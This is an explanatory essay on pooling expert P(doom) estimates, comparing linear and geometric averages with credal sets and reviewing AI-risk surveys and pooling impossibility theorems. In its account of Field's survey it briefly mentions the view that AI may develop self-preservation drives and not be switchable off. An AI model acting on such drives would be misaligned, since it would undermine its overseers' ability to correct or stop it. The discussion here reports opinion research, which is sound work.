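# Representing expert disagreement about AI risk as a set of probabilities

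## From many expert probabilities to an average or a set

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an irreversible loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and forecasters have published estimates ranging from well under 1% to above 90%. People who use these estimates, whether to write a headline or set a policy, usually average them. A smaller tradition in philosophy and statistics preserves the spread of estimates by representing the group's opinion as a set of probabilities.

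### Credences, odds and averages

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Odds express the same degree of belief as the ratio of the probability that the proposition is true to the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.25 corresponds to odds of 1 to 3.

People have credences in many propositions, and those credences have to fit together. A probability function assigns a number to every proposition under discussion and follows three rules: no number is below 0, a certain truth gets 1, and if two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. Somebody who assigns a probability of 0.25 to a catastrophe must therefore assign a probability of 0.75 to its not happening.

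Under Bayes' rule, a person who learns E should change their credence in X to their old credence in X given E, which is P(X and E) divided by P(E). For a yes-or-no question, the statistician Peter Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, writes the rule in a handier form, as posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the proposition is true, divided by its probability if the proposition is false. If a person puts the odds of a catastrophe at 1 to 19, then learns something twice as probable if a catastrophe will happen as if it won't, their odds should move to 2 to 19, and their credence should rise from 0.05 to about 0.095.

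Now take three invented experts, A, B and C, and let D be the proposition that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Expert | Credence in D | Odds for D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 1 to 999 |
| B | 0.05 | 1 to 19 |
| C | 0.25 | 1 to 3 |

The list of the three experts' probability functions is called a profile, and a pooling rule is any rule that turns a profile into a group opinion. In *Opinion Pooling*, Elkin and Pettigrew (2025) mention four uses for a group opinion: summarising a panel for a policymaker, checking a group's track record, revising one's own view after hearing the others, and deciding on the group's behalf. They doubt that any one rule suits all four.

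The most familiar rule is the linear pool, a weighted arithmetic average. With equal weights, it gives D a probability of (0.001 + 0.05 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.100. Equal weights are common in practice. For example, a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of reactor accidents used them (Stewart and Ojea Quintana, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling with Imprecise Probabilities*). Other weights are allowed as long as they sum to 1, even if one expert gets all the weight.

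Another candidate is the median, here B's 0.05.

A third is the geometric pool. For each possible outcome, it raises each expert's probability to the power of that expert's weight and multiplies the results together. It then rescales the products so that they sum to 1. For a yes-or-no event, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. The odds against D are 999, 19 and 3. Their product is 56,943, and its cube root is about 38.5, so the group's odds for D are 1 to 38.5, a probability of about 0.025.

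So the answer is 10%, 5% or 2.5%, and this fourfold difference comes from the scale used for averaging, not from any fact about AI. When probabilities are added, the difference between 0.001 and 0.05 matters little, and C alone supplies five-sixths of the total. On the odds scale, A is the outlier, because A and B differ by a factor of about 53, while B and C differ by a factor of only about 6. A regulator committed to acting on any risk above 8% would act on the linear pool but not on the other two. There may be good reasons to prefer one average to another, but somebody has to give them, and they rarely accompany a headline figure.

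### Keeping the experts' functions as a set

Alternatively, the pooling rule can return more than one probability function. In the simplest version, the group's opinion is the set of A, B and C's functions, which gives D the probabilities {0.001, 0.05, 0.25}. Such a set is called a credal set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares it to a committee in which each member holds one of the functions and the members together represent a single person's beliefs. With an expert panel, the members are actual people. Bayes' rule updates each function on new evidence, and the updated functions form the new set.

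Stewart and Ojea Quintana work mainly with a larger set, the convex hull, which holds the experts' functions together with every weighted average of them. Half of A and half of C gives D a probability of 0.1255; other weights give other values, and between them they fill the whole interval from 0.001 to 0.25, written [0.001, 0.25]. (Whether these in-between opinions belong in the set is a matter of dispute among people who favour sets.)

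The lower probability of D is the smallest that any member of the set gives it, 0.001, and the upper probability is the largest, 0.25. Including the compromises changes neither bound. The bounds for a proposition fix the bounds for its negation, because the member that gives D the highest probability gives its negation the lowest. So "no catastrophe by 2100" has a lower probability of 0.75 and an upper probability of 0.999.

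A credal set can contain information that its upper and lower bounds leave out. Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, states the principle that whatever holds for every function in the set holds for the opinion, and some of what holds for every function does not show up in the bounds. Suppose each of the three experts thinks that a catastrophe could come only through loss of control over an AI system or deliberate misuse of one, and that loss of control is three times as likely to be the cause. The probabilities then run from 0.00075 to 0.1875 for loss of control and from 0.00025 to 0.0625 for misuse. Because these intervals overlap, someone who had only the intervals could not tell that all three experts think loss of control is more likely. Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, makes the same point with a football match. Three comparative judgements about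 a win, a draw and a loss generate upper and lower probabilities, but a larger set of functions fits those same bounds and does not support all the conclusions that the judgements did.

### What an interval can mean

Suppose a newspaper prints "P(doom): 0.1% to 25%". Quite different situations could lie behind the figure.

A single researcher's interval might reflect poor measurement. The researcher may have a definite credence but never have worked it out, or the questionnaire may have been too crude to capture it. Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, calls this the "black box" reading, a metaphor he takes from the statistician I. J. Good. The box contains exactly one probability function, and the functions in the set are rival hypotheses about which one it is. Better questions would narrow the interval, ideally to a point.

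Or the researcher may know what they believe and still hold no single probability, because they judge that the evidence does not warrant one. Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University, found this case more interesting and defended it as rational. On his "permissibility" reading, the researcher may use any of several probability functions to calculate what to expect from an action, and none of them is the hidden true one. More skilful questioning does not change this interval, though more evidence might.

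One could suspect that this is a distinction without a difference. Levi's reply uses a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Offered $100 if the ball is red or $100 if it is black, many people choose red. Offered $100 for "red or yellow" or $100 for "black or yellow", many of the same people choose "black or yellow". No single probability function makes both choices best: the first requires red to be more probable than black, and the second requires the reverse, since yellow counts equally on both sides. If these people have one precise function that they cannot quite make out, they have made a mistake somewhere. If their opinion about black and yellow is indeterminate, Levi argues, they may make both choices without irrationality. What a person may reasonably do therefore depends on which kind of interval they have.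 (Levi kept the word "imprecise" for the measurement problem and "indeterminate" for the other. Most later writers use "imprecise" for both.)

A, B and C fit neither description. Each has one exact credence and has stated it exactly. The interval [0.001, 0.25] describes how they differ from one another, and if A left the panel it would become [0.05, 0.25] without anybody changing their mind. To move from the group's spread to an indeterminate opinion, somebody has to treat the group as an agent with an opinion of its own, or adopt the set as their own state of belief. Stewart and Ojea Quintana take that step for groups seeking a consensus, and think that a decision maker outside the group could use the same set. The step may be a good one, but it needs an argument beyond the fact that experts disagree.

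A credal set is easily confused with the more familiar confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a sampling procedure that would, over many repetitions, produce intervals containing the true value 95% of the time. The range [0.001, 0.25] comes from three experts' judgments, so it has no coverage rate, and there is no "true P(D)" that each expert is measuring with some error. A confidence interval for an average also tends to narrow as the sample grows, whereas adding an expert can only widen a credal set's range or leave it unchanged.

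A credal set also differs from a probability distribution over probabilities because it assigns no weights to its members. Suppose somebody thinks each expert is equally likely to have the right number. Their own probability for D is then the average of 0.001, 0.05 and 0.25, which is the linear pool again. If they instead spread their confidence evenly over the whole interval, their probability is 0.1255. Any weighting produces a single credence for betting on D, so a person who has one holds a precise opinion. Without weights, one cannot infer from a credal set that the middle of the range is more likely to be right than the ends.

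### Shared ground and betting prices

Doubts about putting a number on every belief go back at least to 1921, when John Maynard Keynes argued that some probabilities cannot even be ranked against each other, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*. The case for representing a disagreeing group with a set of probabilities draws on later work by Levi on consensus and Walley on betting.

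In *Consensus as shared agreement and outcome of inquiry* (2012, first published in 1985), Levi distinguishes two uses of "consensus". People who want to settle a disagreement by investigation first identify what they already agree on, so that the starting point doesn't include anyone's contested view. This is consensus as shared agreement. If the investigation goes well, they reach a common answer, which is consensus as the outcome of inquiry. For plain beliefs, they start with the beliefs everyone holds and suspend judgement on the rest.

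Levi argued that a single probability function cannot represent what experts agree on at the outset of an inquiry. Suppose A, B and C all adopt 0.100. None of them held that view before, and no experiment or observation has led them to it. A has multiplied their estimate by a hundred, and C has cut theirs by more than half. They may have struck a bargain, and Stewart and Ojea Quintana, who take up Levi's argument, grant that a bargain can be useful to a group. But the experts neither shared this figure at the outset nor discovered it through inquiry. They do agree that D's probability is no lower than 0.001 and no higher than 0.25, and a set can represent that agreement while leaving the rest open. The argument is strongest for a panel about to do research together, and weaker for a minister who needs one figure quickly and never supposed that the experts agreed on it.

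Walley interprets the bounds as betting prices. In the standard theory of subjective probability, a credence is a fair price for a bet. Wheeler's *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* illustrates this with a contract that pays 1 euro if some proposition is true. A person with credence 0.7 is equally willing to buy or sell it at 70 cents. Walley calls the assumption that everybody always has one such price for buying and selling a bet the "Bayesian dogma of precision". Without that assumption, the lower probability is the most a person would pay for the contract, and the upper probability is the least they would accept for selling it. Between those prices, the person isn't committed to buying or selling. Wheeler credits the idea of using two prices to C. A. B. Smith and Peter Williams, and Walley developed it into a full theory in a 1991 book.

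Ignorance alone can create such a gap. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of a game-show contestant who will draw a ball from an urn and win 10,000 euros if it is green and 5,000 if it is red. A cautious contestant who knows only that there are no other colours will pay up to 5,000 euros to play and will not sell the chance for less than 10,000.

Disagreement within a panel has the same effect. Suppose a contract pays $100 if D is true. The contract is only a device for expressing opinions, since if D were true nobody would be alive to collect the money or in a position to enjoy it. A values the contract at 10 cents, B at $5 and C at $25. Elkin and Pettigrew set the group's highest buying price at the lowest of these values and its lowest selling price at the highest, so that the group never makes a trade that any member thinks is a losing one.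 If the group instead traded at the linear pool's price of about $10, A would think it overpaid by nearly $10 when buying, and C would think it charged about $15 too little when selling.

Lower probabilities have the same mathematics whether they come from betting prices or from a panel of experts. They meet Walley's consistency condition, which he calls coherence, exactly when they are the lowest values taken by some set of probability functions. Walley lists bounds on a collection of expert opinions among the uses of the wider theory. The drawback of using a set, as the example shows, is that the group is not committed to any trade between 10 cents and $25, and most of the prices at which anyone might want its advice about D are in that range.

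## How far apart the published estimates are

### Surveys and panels

The newest large panel on AI catastrophe was the ninth round of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). It ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave this a probability of 2% by 2100 if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is no more than a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's summary gives only medians, and a median of 10% could come from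 near-unanimous answers or from answers ranging from zero to 90%.

The best public record of the spread is a survey from autumn 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports responses from 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question about how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) adds that the standard deviation was 23 percentage points, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. A credal set built from all 1,321 answers would therefore put no limit on the probability. AI Impacts, the organisation behind the survey,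 ran it again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still listed those results as coming soon in October 2025, and the 2023 figures seem to be the latest available.

Other groups give much higher numbers. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in existential risk work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. Half of the answers lay between 14% and 50%. None was below 5%, whereas at least half of the AI Impacts respondents answered 5% or less. The organisers warn that most people who attend such a meeting have already decided that the risk deserves their attention.

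The audience at a public event at Harvard University gave a still higher mean estimate, 50.5%, on a version of the AI Impacts question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to who chose to attend and to changes in the question, which offered ranges to tick and included the word "unimpeded". AI had also advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey.

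Kauk also put the original question to 241 large language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation of their answers was a fifth of the researchers'. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Anyone who asks a chatbot for P(doom) is therefore likely to get something close to a pooled figure, which leaves out most of the disagreement.

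### Public statements

Individual researchers also gave public estimates in 2026. In September, an Anthropic safety researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" in the next ten years at more than 10% (Tom's Hardware, *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*). Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, gave human extinction at least a 10% chance and called that "ridiculously high" (The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*). In October, the AI safety researcher Irving wrote of "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI (Irving 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

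Some of the most quoted statements contain no number. In September, Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he called the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high", according to Forbes Australia. Any probability entered in a profile for either statement would be a guess. "At least 10%" is only slightly better, since it leaves everything from 10% to 100% open.

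The figures usually cited for the two ends of the range are older. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven well-known people, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9% to Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, at under 0.01%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) instead gives LeCun's figure as under 1%, citing a 2023 post of his. The difference would be hard to see on a chart running from 0 to 100%, but if LeCun's opinion fixed the lower probability of a credal set, the choice of source would change that probability by a factor of a hundred.

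### What discussion changed

Perhaps the experts differ only because they haven't heard each other's arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice.

The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and specialists and gave them incentives to persuade one another. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, defined as a population below 5,000, the median of 88 superforecasters was 0.38% and the median of 29 AI experts was 3%. For a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 2.13% and 12%. Few participants changed their views, according to a summary on Longterm Wiki. The experts were also more likely to have attended meetups of effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk (42%, compared with 9% of the superforecasters). About half of the experts dropped out,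 so those who stayed may not be representative of the profession.

The institute followed this in 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people who disagree. It recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Each participant spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project. Participants estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100, meaning extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which world output stays below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years.

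The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, so the ratio between them fell from 250 to about 170. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which the organisers took as moderate evidence against the idea that the dispute persists because of low effort or misunderstanding. The project shows that well-informed disagreement of this size can persist after a long conversation, but its 22 participants were all selected because they disagreed, so it can't show how a typical researcher would respond to the same process.

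### Different questions under one name

These figures all circulate as estimates of P(doom), but they answer different questions.

| Respondents | Outcome | Deadline or condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP experts, 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | By 2100, given rapid AI progress | 10% |
| The same experts | The same | By 2100, given slow AI progress | 2% |
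| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | Before 2100 | 25% |
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI | None | 5% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | By 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | The same | By 2100 | 0.38% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | By 2100 | 20% |
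| Sceptical group, 2023 | The same | By 2100 | 0.12% |

The summit's question does not mention AI. A study can also use "catastrophe" for something far short of the end of humanity. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports the views of 272 experts, and defines a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The experts think that if nobody acts over the next five years, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each have a more than 10% chance of reaching that level. The threshold matters a lot. In LEAP, the median expert gave a 62% probability to an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

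A credal set for D has to contain each expert's probability for the same D. Surveys collect only a value or two from each person, rather than a complete probability function that would give a value for any of these outcomes. When one outcome includes another, an expert's probability for the narrower outcome sets a lower limit on their probability for the wider one. For example, an expert who gives extinction 3% must give "extinction or disempowerment" at least 3%, but nobody can infer from this how much the expert would add for disempowerment.

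Conditional estimates are harder to convert into unconditional ones. If an expert gives catastrophe a 10% chance under rapid progress and a 2% chance otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance, their unconditional probability of catastrophe is 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%. We can't simply put LEAP's two medians into this formula, because the person who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

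The same problem affects a widely quoted 2023 result, in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes clear that they were assuming AI comes to outperform humans at all tasks. For many experts this assumption changes little. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% probability to most of the panel agreeing, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. For someone who shares that forecast and thinks only such a system could cause a catastrophe, a conditional 10% becomes 8% overall. For a sceptic who thinks such systems have a 5% chance of arriving, it becomes 0.5%.

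The best evidence on how much of the overall spread wording could explain comes from groups that answered more than one version of the question. In the adversarial collaboration, the organisers also asked about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose from 0.12% to 1% and the concerned group's from 20% to 32%, which cut the ratio between them from about 170 to 32. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median was nearly six times as high for the deaths of 10% of humanity as for extinction, and the experts' was four times as high. A time limit seems to make less difference to AI researchers' answers. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a mean of 14.4% for the 2023 survey when the question covered only the next 100 years, compared with 16.2% for the open-ended version.

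One person can sincerely give several figures. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, that a takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time, so the chance of such a takeover leading to extinction is roughly 9%. A newspaper could fairly report either 35% or 9% as Shlegeris's P(doom).

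Differences in wording can move an answer by a factor of four or five, sometimes eight, which makes a list of estimates that mixes wordings worthless as a credal set. But these differences are too small to explain the disagreement, since people who answered an identical question still ranged from 0% to 100% in one study and differed by a factor of 170 in another. Some people may also read the same question differently. Several summit attendees said they would not count an outcome as disempowerment if human values still shaped the future, and one put extinction below 10% while seeing a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. A reader who expects an AI takeover to come with a booming economy and some surviving humans made a similar complaint about the adversarial collaboration's definition. Someone with that view could be very worried and still report a low number.

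### Are there two clusters?

The adversarial collaboration produced two clusters of estimates, one near zero and one somewhere above 20%, with the average falling in the empty range between them. These clusters were bound to appear, because the organisers recruited one group because it was worried about AI risk and another because it was not. The result is therefore not evidence that experts in general fall into two camps.

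Lists of famous people also tend to leave out estimates in the middle. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists eleven people, of whom ten give figures that reach 10% or more and one gives a figure under 0.01%. The median AI researcher in 2023 answered 5%, which falls in the gap between them. People get onto such lists by being known for a strong opinion, and an estimate of around 5% rarely makes anyone known.

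In the broad AI Impacts sample, by contrast, half of the answers lie between 0% and 5% and the rest range up to 100%, which pulls the mean to more than three times the median. This looks more like one large cluster with a long tail than two camps, although the quantiles alone don't rule out a smaller second peak. The summit's 59 answers peak between 20% and 29%, with a second group at 50% and above. That group may be real, or it may partly reflect people's tendency to say "fifty-fifty".

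Apparently no one has published a formal test of whether P(doom) estimates have two peaks. The raw AI Impacts answers are public, so a statistician could run one, such as Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a sample departs from the closest single-peaked distribution. Round numbers would complicate the test, because answers cluster at 1%, 5%, 10% and 50% whatever people's underlying opinions are.

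The number of peaks in a chart of experts' answers also depends on the chart's scale. Suppose 50 experts say 0.02% and 50 say 5%. A bar chart with bars ten percentage points wide puts all 100 in the first bar. A logarithmic chart, with one bar for each factor of ten, puts them in two bars with an empty one between. If half instead say 15% and half say 85%, the ordinary chart has two distant bars and the logarithmic chart has one. In general, if f(p) is the density of answers at probability p, their density on a base-10 logarithmic scale is about 2.3 × p × f(p). The factor of p lowers the curve near zero and raises it at higher probabilities, which can create or remove a peak.

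Zeros are a further problem because a logarithmic scale can't show them. Kauk's logarithmic chart of the researchers' answers puts every value of 0.1% or less, including 0%, at the bottom of the axis. The middle 90% of answers starts at 0%, so about one researcher in twenty, or more, answered zero. A reader who saw these answers stacked together might think the researchers who gave them shared a view, but the group would include people who think catastrophe is impossible and people who rounded down from 0.4%.

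The better scale depends on the purpose. Differences in expected deaths depend on percentage points, so for that purpose 0.12% and 0.01% are practically the same. Odds are better for measuring how much evidence would bring two people together. The sceptics' 0.12% is odds of about 1 to 832, and the concerned group's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so a sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 208 to reach the concerned group's median.

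### Two outlooks in Field's survey

Field's survey comes closest to finding two camps in a wider sample, though it measured attitudes and reports no distribution of probabilities. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers, mostly from a single safety fellowship. Respondents rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", reported how well they knew certain technical terms, and read one of four short passages before rating the statements again.

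The answers fell into two patterns. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that others generally overstate catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected AI to develop drives for self-preservation and wanted researchers to worry about catastrophe. Field concludes that there are two distinct worldviews.

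The correlations don't show that the respondents fall into two groups. Answers would correlate in the same way if people were spread evenly between the two outlooks, with most of them somewhere in the middle. Field's percentages suggest that many respondents held a mix of the two outlooks, since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if nearly everyone rated both statements, at least about a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both.

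Field attributes the disagreement to differences in familiarity with AI safety concepts. Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" at least fairly well. It refers to the tendency of agents with different final goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying in operation. Respondents who knew the term better were less inclined to think that people overstate the risks (correlation −0.23). The difference was larger for "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors: 15% of those who knew the term well agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others.

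Field infers that some scepticism may come from not having read the safety literature. But a correlation of −0.23 accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and worry could just as well lead people to read the literature. Part of the correlation may also come from the ten or so safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more concerned than anyone else. None of the four reading passages in the survey had a clear effect on opinions. The sceptics in the 2023 collaboration are also hard to fit into this explanation. They spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could state the case for concern well, but their median probability rose by only 0.02 percentage points.

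## Conditions that a set can meet and an average cannot

Different averages of the same three opinions give D a probability of 10%, 5% or 2.5%. To choose between pooling rules, statisticians and philosophers list conditions that a good rule should meet and work out which rules meet them. The main result is that, for a short list of plausible conditions, no acceptable rule meets them all if it must return a single probability function. The conditions no longer conflict if the rule may return a set of probability functions.

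### Six conditions

Let P₁, …, Pₙ be the experts' probability functions, and F(P₁, …, Pₙ) the function that the pooling rule F returns.

| Condition | Statement |
|---|---|
| Unanimity preservation | If P₁ = … = Pₙ, then F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = P₁ |
| Eventwise independence | F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) = G(X, P₁(X), …, Pₙ(X)) for some fixed function G |
| Marginalisation | For any X in a smaller family of propositions, F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) = F(P₁′, …, Pₙ′)(X), where Pᵢ′ is Pᵢ restricted to that family |
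| Boundedness | F(P₁, …, Pₙ)(X) lies between the smallest and the largest Pᵢ(X) |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no expert i such that F(P₁, …, Pₙ) = Pᵢ for every profile |
| External Bayesianity | F(P₁^λ, …, Pₙ^λ) = F(P₁, …, Pₙ)^λ, where ^λ marks an update on shared evidence |

Unanimity preservation applies only when the experts agree on everything. A stronger, local version applies to each proposition separately, so if every expert gives X a probability of 0.1, the group should too, whatever the experts think about everything else. Boundedness is stronger still. It is hard to object to when the experts all have the same evidence, but less compelling when they don't. Elkin and Pettigrew retell a case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of a drug dose and learns that an equally good colleague is 96% sure of it. The doctor should probably become more than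 97% sure, but a bounded rule keeps the pair's probability between 96% and 97%.

Eventwise independence requires the group's probability for X to depend only on the experts' probabilities for X. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, give two practical arguments for this condition. It lets a panel split a large question into small ones and pool them separately, and it prevents anyone from shifting the group's answer to one question by adding another to the agenda. Without it, survey answers about D alone might not determine the group's probability for D. Dietrich and List doubt the condition for artificial composites such as "snow or wind", because the group's probability should arguably also depend on what its members think about snow and about wind separately.

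A pooling rule satisfies marginalisation exactly when it is eventwise independent, as the statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981. Suppose a panel has opinions about loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe, and a minister cares only about whether a catastrophe happens (D). The panel can pool its full opinions and then calculate the probability of D, or each expert can first combine the two causes into D and the panel can pool those probabilities. Under marginalisation, both methods give the same number.

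Non-dictatorship has sensible exceptions. Letting one person's view decide the group's can be reasonable when, for example, an intelligence chief has read every report and each of the other officers has read a few. Few people would want one expert's view to decide the result of a panel on AI risk.

External Bayesianity requires that experts who agree on how probable a piece of evidence is under each possible outcome get the same result whether they update and then pool, or pool and then update. The symbol λ stands for the list of those probabilities. To update, an expert multiplies the probability of each outcome by its entry in the list and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Madansky introduced the condition in a 1964 RAND memorandum, *Externally Bayesian Groups*, reasoning that a rational group's decisions should look to an outsider like those of a single Bayesian. Others have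 added practical reasons. Elkin and Pettigrew imagine a company whose liability for an injury depends on how probable its board thought the injury was. If the order of pooling and updating changes that probability, it could change the verdict. Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, mention that a clever bookmaker could exploit a group that violates the condition, as could anyone who controls when the evidence comes out.

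### Why no average meets all of them

Suppose there are at least three mutually exclusive possibilities, such as loss of control, misuse and no catastrophe. Aczél and Wagner (1980) and McConway (1981) proved that any rule that is eventwise independent and preserves unanimity must then be a linear pool with fixed weights.

If all the experts give X the same probability, the group must give it that probability too. The group's probability for X does not depend on their other opinions, so we can assume those are identical too, and then unanimity preservation applies. In particular, if every expert gives X a probability of zero, so does the group.

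Now suppose that every expert gives misuse a probability of zero, and that their probabilities for loss of control are a = (a₁, …, aₙ). The group's probability for "loss of control or misuse" must then equal its probability for loss of control. If the experts instead give loss of control zero and misuse the probabilities a, the group's probability for "loss of control or misuse" must equal its probability for misuse. The experts' probabilities for "loss of control or misuse" are a in both cases, so the rule must turn a into the same number, G(a), whichever of the three propositions a is about.

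Finally, let a be the experts' probabilities for loss of control and b their probabilities for misuse. The group's probabilities must be additive, so G(a + b) = G(a) + G(b). A nonnegative function with this property must be a weighted sum, w₁a₁ + … + wₙaₙ. The weights sum to 1 because the group must be certain of anything that every expert is certain of.

The proviso about three possibilities is needed because the median also qualifies on a yes-or-no question. With a third outcome, the medians may not add up to 1. If three experts each rule out a different outcome and split their confidence evenly between the other two, each outcome has a median of 0.5, and the medians add up to 1.5.

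The theorem also rules out giving specialists more weight on their own subject. Suppose a specialist in loss of control gives loss of control a probability of 0.7 and misuse 0.1, while a specialist in misuse gives the reverse. A group that deferred to each specialist on their own subject would give each outcome 0.7, but the two outcomes can't both happen, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1.

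That leaves linear pools, which mishandle evidence. Let W be a warning event, such as a serious but contained loss of control over an AI system. A, B and C agree that W has a probability of 0.6 if D is true and 0.1 if D is false. Suppose W then happens.

| Expert | D before W | W | D after W |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.001 | 0.1005 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.125 | 0.24 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.667 |

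If the group first averages the experts' probabilities with equal weights, it starts at 0.100 and updates to 0.401. If the experts update first, their average is 0.304. The experts have all seen W and agree about what it means, yet the group's probability of catastrophe differs by about ten percentage points depending on whether they average before or after updating. A regulator that would halt a project at 35% would halt this one only if the group averaged first.

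A formula published by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in 1968 explains the gap. If a group pools two functions P and Q with weights w and 1 − w and then learns E, it ends up with an average of their updated opinions, but the weight on P is now

w′ = w × P(E) / (w × P(E) + (1 − w) × Q(E)).

Updating the pool shifts weight towards whoever gave E the higher probability. C gave W more than twice the probability that A did, so the equal weights become about 22% for A, 28% for B and 50% for C. Averaging the experts' updated probabilities with the old weights therefore gives a different result. For two people, Madansky's theorem allows three exceptions: both gave E the same probability, both have the same opinion about the proposition after updating, or one of them had all the weight from the start. A rule can guarantee only the last exception, a dictator, because the other two depend on what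 the experts think.

Therefore, no rule that returns a single function can combine unanimity preservation, eventwise independence, non-dictatorship and external Bayesianity. One could try to avoid this result by applying the rule to fewer profiles. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) shows that the order of updating and pooling need not matter on a restricted domain of opinions that share some common ground. This seems to help little with AI risk, where the experts' probabilities for D differ by factors of hundreds and their probabilities for any event that bears on D will usually differ too.

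### Averages that handle evidence well

The geometric pool passes the test with W. Each expert's odds go up by a factor of 6, so the geometric mean of the odds does too, and either route takes the group from 0.025 to 0.135. This works only if the weights sum to 1, as *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) notes. If each of the three experts had a weight of 1, the group would count W three times.

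The price is eventwise independence. Take two experts who both give D a probability of 0.10. One assigns 0.09 to loss of control and 0.01 to misuse, and the other does the reverse. The geometric means are 0.03 for loss of control, 0.03 for misuse and 0.9 for no catastrophe, and after rescaling the group gives D a probability of 0.0625. Both experts said 10% and the group says about 6%, which is outside their range. Had nobody asked about causes, the same rule would have returned 10%. (Elkin and Pettigrew give a similar case with two forecasters who agree about the chance of rain but not about how heavy it will be.)

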